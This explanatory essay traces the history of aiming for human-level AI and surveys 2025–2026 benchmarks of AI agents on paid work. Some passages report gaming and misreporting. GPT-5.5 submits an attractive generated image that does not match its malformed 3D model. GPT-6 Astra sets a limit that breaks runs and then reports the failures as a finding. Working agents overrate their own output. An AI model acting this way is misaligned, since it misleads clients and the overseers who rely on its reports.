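Langley's 2011 symposium on cognitive systems had 76 registrants, a turnout described on EIS Blog as excellent for a first year. His stated objective was to explain intelligence in computational terms and reproduce the whole range of human mental abilities in machines, which nearly repeated the wording of the 1955 proposal. He wanted work on high-level thinking, structured representations and complete systems. Participants also discussed how to evaluate complete systems, since standard problem sets did not suit them and showing that a system worked on a new problem was no longer enough. The meetings grew into an annual conference with its own journal, *Advances in Cognitive Systems*.

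The roadmap began at the University of Tennessee in October 2009, where Adams and colleagues found that they lacked a clear starting point and an agreed goal. They chose infancy as the starting point and Nilsson's machine that could learn any job as the goal, and they charted the development between them along two axes. One followed the psychologist Jean Piaget, who described how a child's thinking develops, from searching for hidden objects in the first two years to reasoning about hypothetical events in adolescence. The other followed Lev Vygotsky, who stressed what children can do with help from parents, teachers and tools such as calculators. They then placed their proposed tests as milestones between birth and adulthood.

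Machines did not acquire skills in the order of Piaget's stages. Language models could write deductive proofs, a skill from his last stage, while robots still had trouble grasping unfamiliar objects, a skill from his first. Adams and colleagues also thought the greatest obstacle was the lack of a common framework for collaborating and comparing results. The groups that advanced fastest over the next decade shared benchmarks but had no common theory of the mind, and they seem to have managed without one.

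Russell's group had complained in 2006 that nobody could compare cognitive architectures properly. In *A Standard Model of the Mind* (2017), Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom described what they took to be common ground, using three architectures, Soar, ACT-R and Sigma. Their model has a long-term store of facts, a separate store of procedures, and modules for perception and movement. It works in cycles, matching rules against its current situation, and learns by acquiring facts, strengthening procedures that lead to rewards, and combining rules into new ones.

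The agreement was narrow. According to Jackson, in *Toward Human-Level Models of Minds*, the three left out a reflective architecture because researchers had not reached a consensus on it. There was also no consensus that Minsky's society of mind was useful. Procedures in the standard model cannot directly inspect or change other procedures, though Rosenbloom told Jackson that Soar and ACT-R may have found a way round this. So the model lacked much of what Minsky and McCarthy had cared about most, namely the upper levels of thinking and a program's knowledge of itself.

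Jackson wanted to put these back. His design, TalaMind, reasons in an internal language with English grammar, although McCarthy had argued in 2008 that a language of thought should be based on mathematical logic. In one simulated story, a character works out how to change its own process for making bread. Jackson admitted that the prototype was far from ready for real use. But his choice of English was a good guess, since language models now work through problems in ordinary sentences, though they learned the language from text rather than from a designer.

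### Cats, go and a trophy in a suitcase

When Minsky wrote in April 2008 that no program could tell a dog from a cat, researchers at Microsoft had just built a security check on the same assumption. Elson, Douceur and colleagues (2007), in *Asirra*, proposed that websites keep out automated programs by showing each visitor twelve photographs and asking which were cats. People passed 99.6 per cent of the time. In October 2008 Philippe Golle, in *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA*, described a program that was right about 82.7 per cent of single photographs. Its chance of getting all twelve right was therefore

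0.827¹² ≈ 0.10

In early 2014 Pierre Sermanet won a public contest on similar photographs with neural networks that were right about 98.9 per cent of the time, which raises the chance of getting twelve photographs right to 0.989¹² ≈ 0.88. Minsky's claim held for six months if the standard is doing much better than chance, and for about six years if it is coming close to human accuracy.

DeepMind's AlphaGo met McCarthy's standard for go, master-level play, in October 2015, when it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0. The following March it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1. One of its neural networks suggested promising moves, another estimated who was winning, and a search procedure used both to look ahead. DeepMind did not program it to divide the board into regions, the step McCarthy had thought go programs were missing.

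His diagnosis still had some merit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a go program stronger than any human. Their program found that KataGo misjudged whether groups of stones that formed a ring would survive, which is a question about one region of the board. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the trick and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a top program.

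Programs took longer to answer the questions that a small child can answer, and the date they succeeded depends on the questions. In 2011 Levesque proposed a test made of sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The program has to identify what is too big, and the answer changes if "big" is replaced with "small". The best program in a 2016 contest scored 58 per cent, when guessing would have scored nearly half. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2019) reported a score of about 90 per cent for a neural network trained on a large amount of text and then on similar sentences.

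By 2019, Minsky's complaint about common sense had lost some of its force for questions in words. But these tests cover only one kind of question, which of two things a word refers to, and a small child can answer many others.

McCarthy's other example was learning science from text. In 2016 the best program in a public contest scored just under 60 per cent on multiple-choice science questions for American 13- and 14-year-olds. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark and colleagues, 2019) reported a score of over 90 per cent on questions without diagrams. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 earned the top mark in the Advanced Placement biology exam and the second-highest in one of the physics exams. It read the questions in English, whereas the Companion of the 2000s had needed its physics problems written in logic. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026),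 Claude Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in black hole physics by November 2026. That is well beyond what McCarthy asked for, though these systems read far more text than any student could.

### Machines and paid work

Nobody has run Nilsson's employment test as he described it, but since 2025 several groups have given AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with ordinary software) the kinds of work people are paid to do.

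The Remote Labor Index is the best known of these tests. Its 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on the Upwork marketplace, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and range from architecture and animation to data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

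When the index appeared in late 2025, the best agent passed 2.5 per cent of the projects. By mid-2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent, about twice the scores of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (Hinchcliffe, *The Looming Labor Cliff*, 2026). The best score had doubled four times in about a year. It cannot keep doubling at that rate for long, because two more doublings would take it past 100 per cent.

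Projects that took people longer were no harder for the models tested by mid-2026. The models could not do some work that is quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, but they finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would have taken a person hours. Nilsson could have expected something like this from Hart's chart, on which machines matched a specialist doctor decades before they matched a child.

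The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human judges with an AI one. The researchers tuned it on earlier models, then applied it to two new ones. The AI judge passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25 per cent for human judges, and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33 per cent. One of GPT-5.5's projects shows why AI judging is hard. The client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a crude, malformed 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that did not match it. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice, and AI judges were not good enough at operating the software. Deciding whether work was done "acceptably", in Nilsson's word, still required expensive human judges.

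Epoch AI, an institute that tracks progress in the field, tested six AI models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas, from designing graphics to planning research. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about the same context as a new employee, and had a single attempt without help. This is close to the version of the employment test in which a machine gets a new recruit's training.

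*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, but that Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The models therefore score 65 per cent on a scale like the one Cohen would have preferred and zero under Nilsson's pass-or-fail rule. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22 per cent of the runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a finding about the models it was testing. The researchers had already dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually got it right first time and Epoch had begun to automate it. Hong repeated the exercise with newer models in November (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026), and again none met the standard for employees.

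Other tests give very different numbers. The College Fix reported on Agents' Last Exam, a test from the University of California, Berkeley. For *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields where they expect AI to earn the most, such as chip design and finance. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* include tasks that take professionals several hours.

| Test | Work | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | 41.3%, Fable 5.2 |
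| Epoch's tasks | 11 tasks from a research institute | 65% of requirements, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra |
| Agents' Last Exam | Over 1,500 tasks in 55 occupations | 0% on the hardest tier, all models tested by mid-2026 |
| GDPx | 206 tasks in 11 fields | 12% in early November 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, law and consulting tasks | 75.5%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 |

Most of the spread probably comes from how the designers chose and marked the tasks, so none of these figures measures the share of human work that machines can do. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index, APEX-Agents and a similar test from OpenAI. They expected progress on these tests to go along with real usefulness, but thought the tasks were too well defined and self-contained for a high score to mean that a machine could do a whole profession. The client's requirements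 had already been worked out and written down, which fits what McCarthy called a bounded informatic situation.

The gaps are larger for Nilsson's test, because the Remote Labor Index excludes physical work, work that needs direct contact with the client, and work that can only be judged over a long period. Only about six of Nilsson's 22 jobs are mainly desk work that involves little of this. Programming is the strongest candidate for a job that machines can already do. Writers at Latent Space, a publication for software engineers, had early access to GPT-6 Astra and called it one of a new class of "fully capable AI Engineers". Machines would score 2 out of 22, or 9 per cent, if examiners passed them in programming and proofreading, and 27 per cent if examiners passed them in all six desk jobs.

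A program without a body could never get past 50 per cent, so it cannot reach Nilsson's own threshold of 80 per cent. Language models have also started to control robots. Hinchcliffe cites a score of 64.9 per cent for Fable 5.2 on simulated tasks with two robot arms, against 29.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. He rightly adds that doing well in a simulation is not the same as having a fleet of working robots.

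OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, gives some support to Davis's objection that technology transforms jobs instead of taking them over whole. It found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours. A score on last year's freelance projects may therefore be a poor predictor of performance on next year's.

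### General systems by another route

Minsky, McCarthy and Nilsson were right that a general system was worth building. Nilsson was also right about cost. No hospital would pay for a teachable machine to automate one job, but a company that sells one model to programmers, lawyers and students can spread the cost over all of them. As Adams and colleagues had asked, users instruct these models in plain English, and nobody rewrites the program when the subject changes from tax to poetry.

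Surprisingly, systems like these came mainly from large neural networks that learned statistical patterns from enormous amounts of text. Minsky had predicted that such networks would never become very clever without reflective levels on top, and McCarthy had doubted that bigger ones would be enough. Minsky also thought a program could hardly learn common sense from the Web, because people seldom write down what everybody knows. But they seem to imply it often enough in what they write. A million stories in which children buy presents, run out of money or are disappointed leave very few possible reasons why Mary shook her piggy bank.

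McCarthy could reply that he asked for new ideas and that some arrived. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, a network design that lets a model weigh every earlier word when it predicts the next. Almost all current language models use some version of it. But the transformer was an idea about training networks efficiently, not about representing knowledge. It came from a team at Google rather than a lone fellow on a grant, and it needed far faster computers than McCarthy thought sufficient.

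The teaching half of Nilsson's plan is the least complete. Hong and colleagues found that models did worst when they had to learn a pattern from examples or use judgment. After seeing many examples of Epoch's graphic style, Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to communicate much. A new designer who made the same mistake would be corrected, and would probably improve by the third attempt. These tests allowed only one attempt, so they did not measure how quickly a model improves with correction, which is what Nilsson most wanted to know.

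There is a good counter-case, because the agents that score well on paid work are more than language models. For the mid-2026 results on the Remote Labor Index, the researchers put each model inside software that let it plan, run programs, look at a screen, click and type. Each model worked on a Linux desktop with over 30 professional applications, including Blender for 3D modelling and Audacity for sound. This closely resembles Nilsson's 1995 proposal for a general program that uses specialised ones as tools. The researchers also added a second agent, a critic, that inspected each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back until it approved the work or the money ran out. They found the critic especially useful because the working agents overrated their own output. Minsky's critics had a similar purpose, though they were much smaller parts and switched on new ways of thinking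 instead of writing reviews.

It is hard to say how much of the progress came from these additions, because the researchers changed the models and the surrounding software together. In the same software, Opus 4.8 scored 8.3 per cent and Fable 5 scored 15.8 per cent. That suggests the model matters a great deal, although Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 a project, against $50 for Opus 4.8, because it cost more to run. Newer models are also better at using a computer. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 per cent on a test of ordinary desktop work and took about 40 minutes a task, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, while an earlier model scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes.

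The resemblance to the integrated systems of the 2000s is also limited. The builders of the virtual sergeant had to decide what information each component would pass to the others. In an agent built on a language model, the parts mostly exchange ordinary text and pictures, and the model selects the tools and interprets the results. One network does the planning, the parsing and much of the common-sense reasoning, and nobody designed it piece by piece. People who wanted integration got it, but most of it happened during training. Errors still occur in choosing the right tool, as with GPT-5.5's bathroom.

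### The argument over the goal

Researchers now argue about whether human-level AI, which most of them call artificial general intelligence or AGI, should be the field's aim. In March 2025 AAAI published a report on the future of AI research by a panel that Francesca Rossi, AAAI's president, had led. The panel surveyed the AI community and got 475 answers, mostly from academics. Of the respondents, 77 per cent preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to pursuing AGI directly. About 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, but 70 per cent opposed halting AGI research until its safety could be fully guaranteed.

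Twenty years earlier, the founders had complained that AAAI's members neglected the goal. These members had considered it but put something else first. Their scepticism about scaling deserves less weight now, because they answered before the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent. That rise does not prove them wrong, because developers also improved training methods and the software around the models over the same period, and "current approaches" is a vague term.

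Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) made the fullest case against the goal in *Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*. They argue that the term creates an illusion of consensus, because people use it to mean different things, and that it makes it easier to get away with weak science. They add that researchers who expect a general system to solve everything can put off hard decisions about what it is for and whom it should serve. They want the field to state specific goals, accept that several are worthwhile, and let more kinds of people choose them.

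The point about consensus is easy to confirm. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Latent Space reported that "Greg says AGI is here", apparently meaning Greg Brockman, the company's president. In November, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), the business professor Ethan Mollick called a newer model "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". Nilsson's test avoids some of this disagreement because it uses a specific list of jobs and a panel can grade the results. It doesn't address the objection that somebody else chose the goal, since the dishwashers and home health aides whose jobs he listed had no say in whether a science should aim to automate their work.

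Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AGI Is Not a Milestone*, object for a different reason. They think no single level of ability will bring sudden economic change, because businesses take years to reorganise around a new technology. Kan and colleagues, who sell analysis to the industry, think it a mistake to choose test tasks by their share of the economy or from a list of occupations, because they expect AI's first trillion dollars of revenue to come from a few fields where the strongest models pay for themselves. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), they add that many tasks already cannot justify the price of Fable 5.2. Theirs is the argument of the researchers Nilsson described as climbers who went off into the green valleys, choosing useful applications over human-level AI, although the models used in those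 applications now come from companies still pursuing human-level AI.

In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch, tried to hand his own job to AI. It failed every task he gave it, but he forecast that this would no longer be true by the end of the decade. Nilsson had estimated a 10 per cent chance that machines could do about 80 per cent of human jobs by 2030. Ho's forecast covers one desk job and does not require AI to do all of it, so it could easily come true by 2030 while the roofers, cleaners and dishwashers Nilsson included are still at work.
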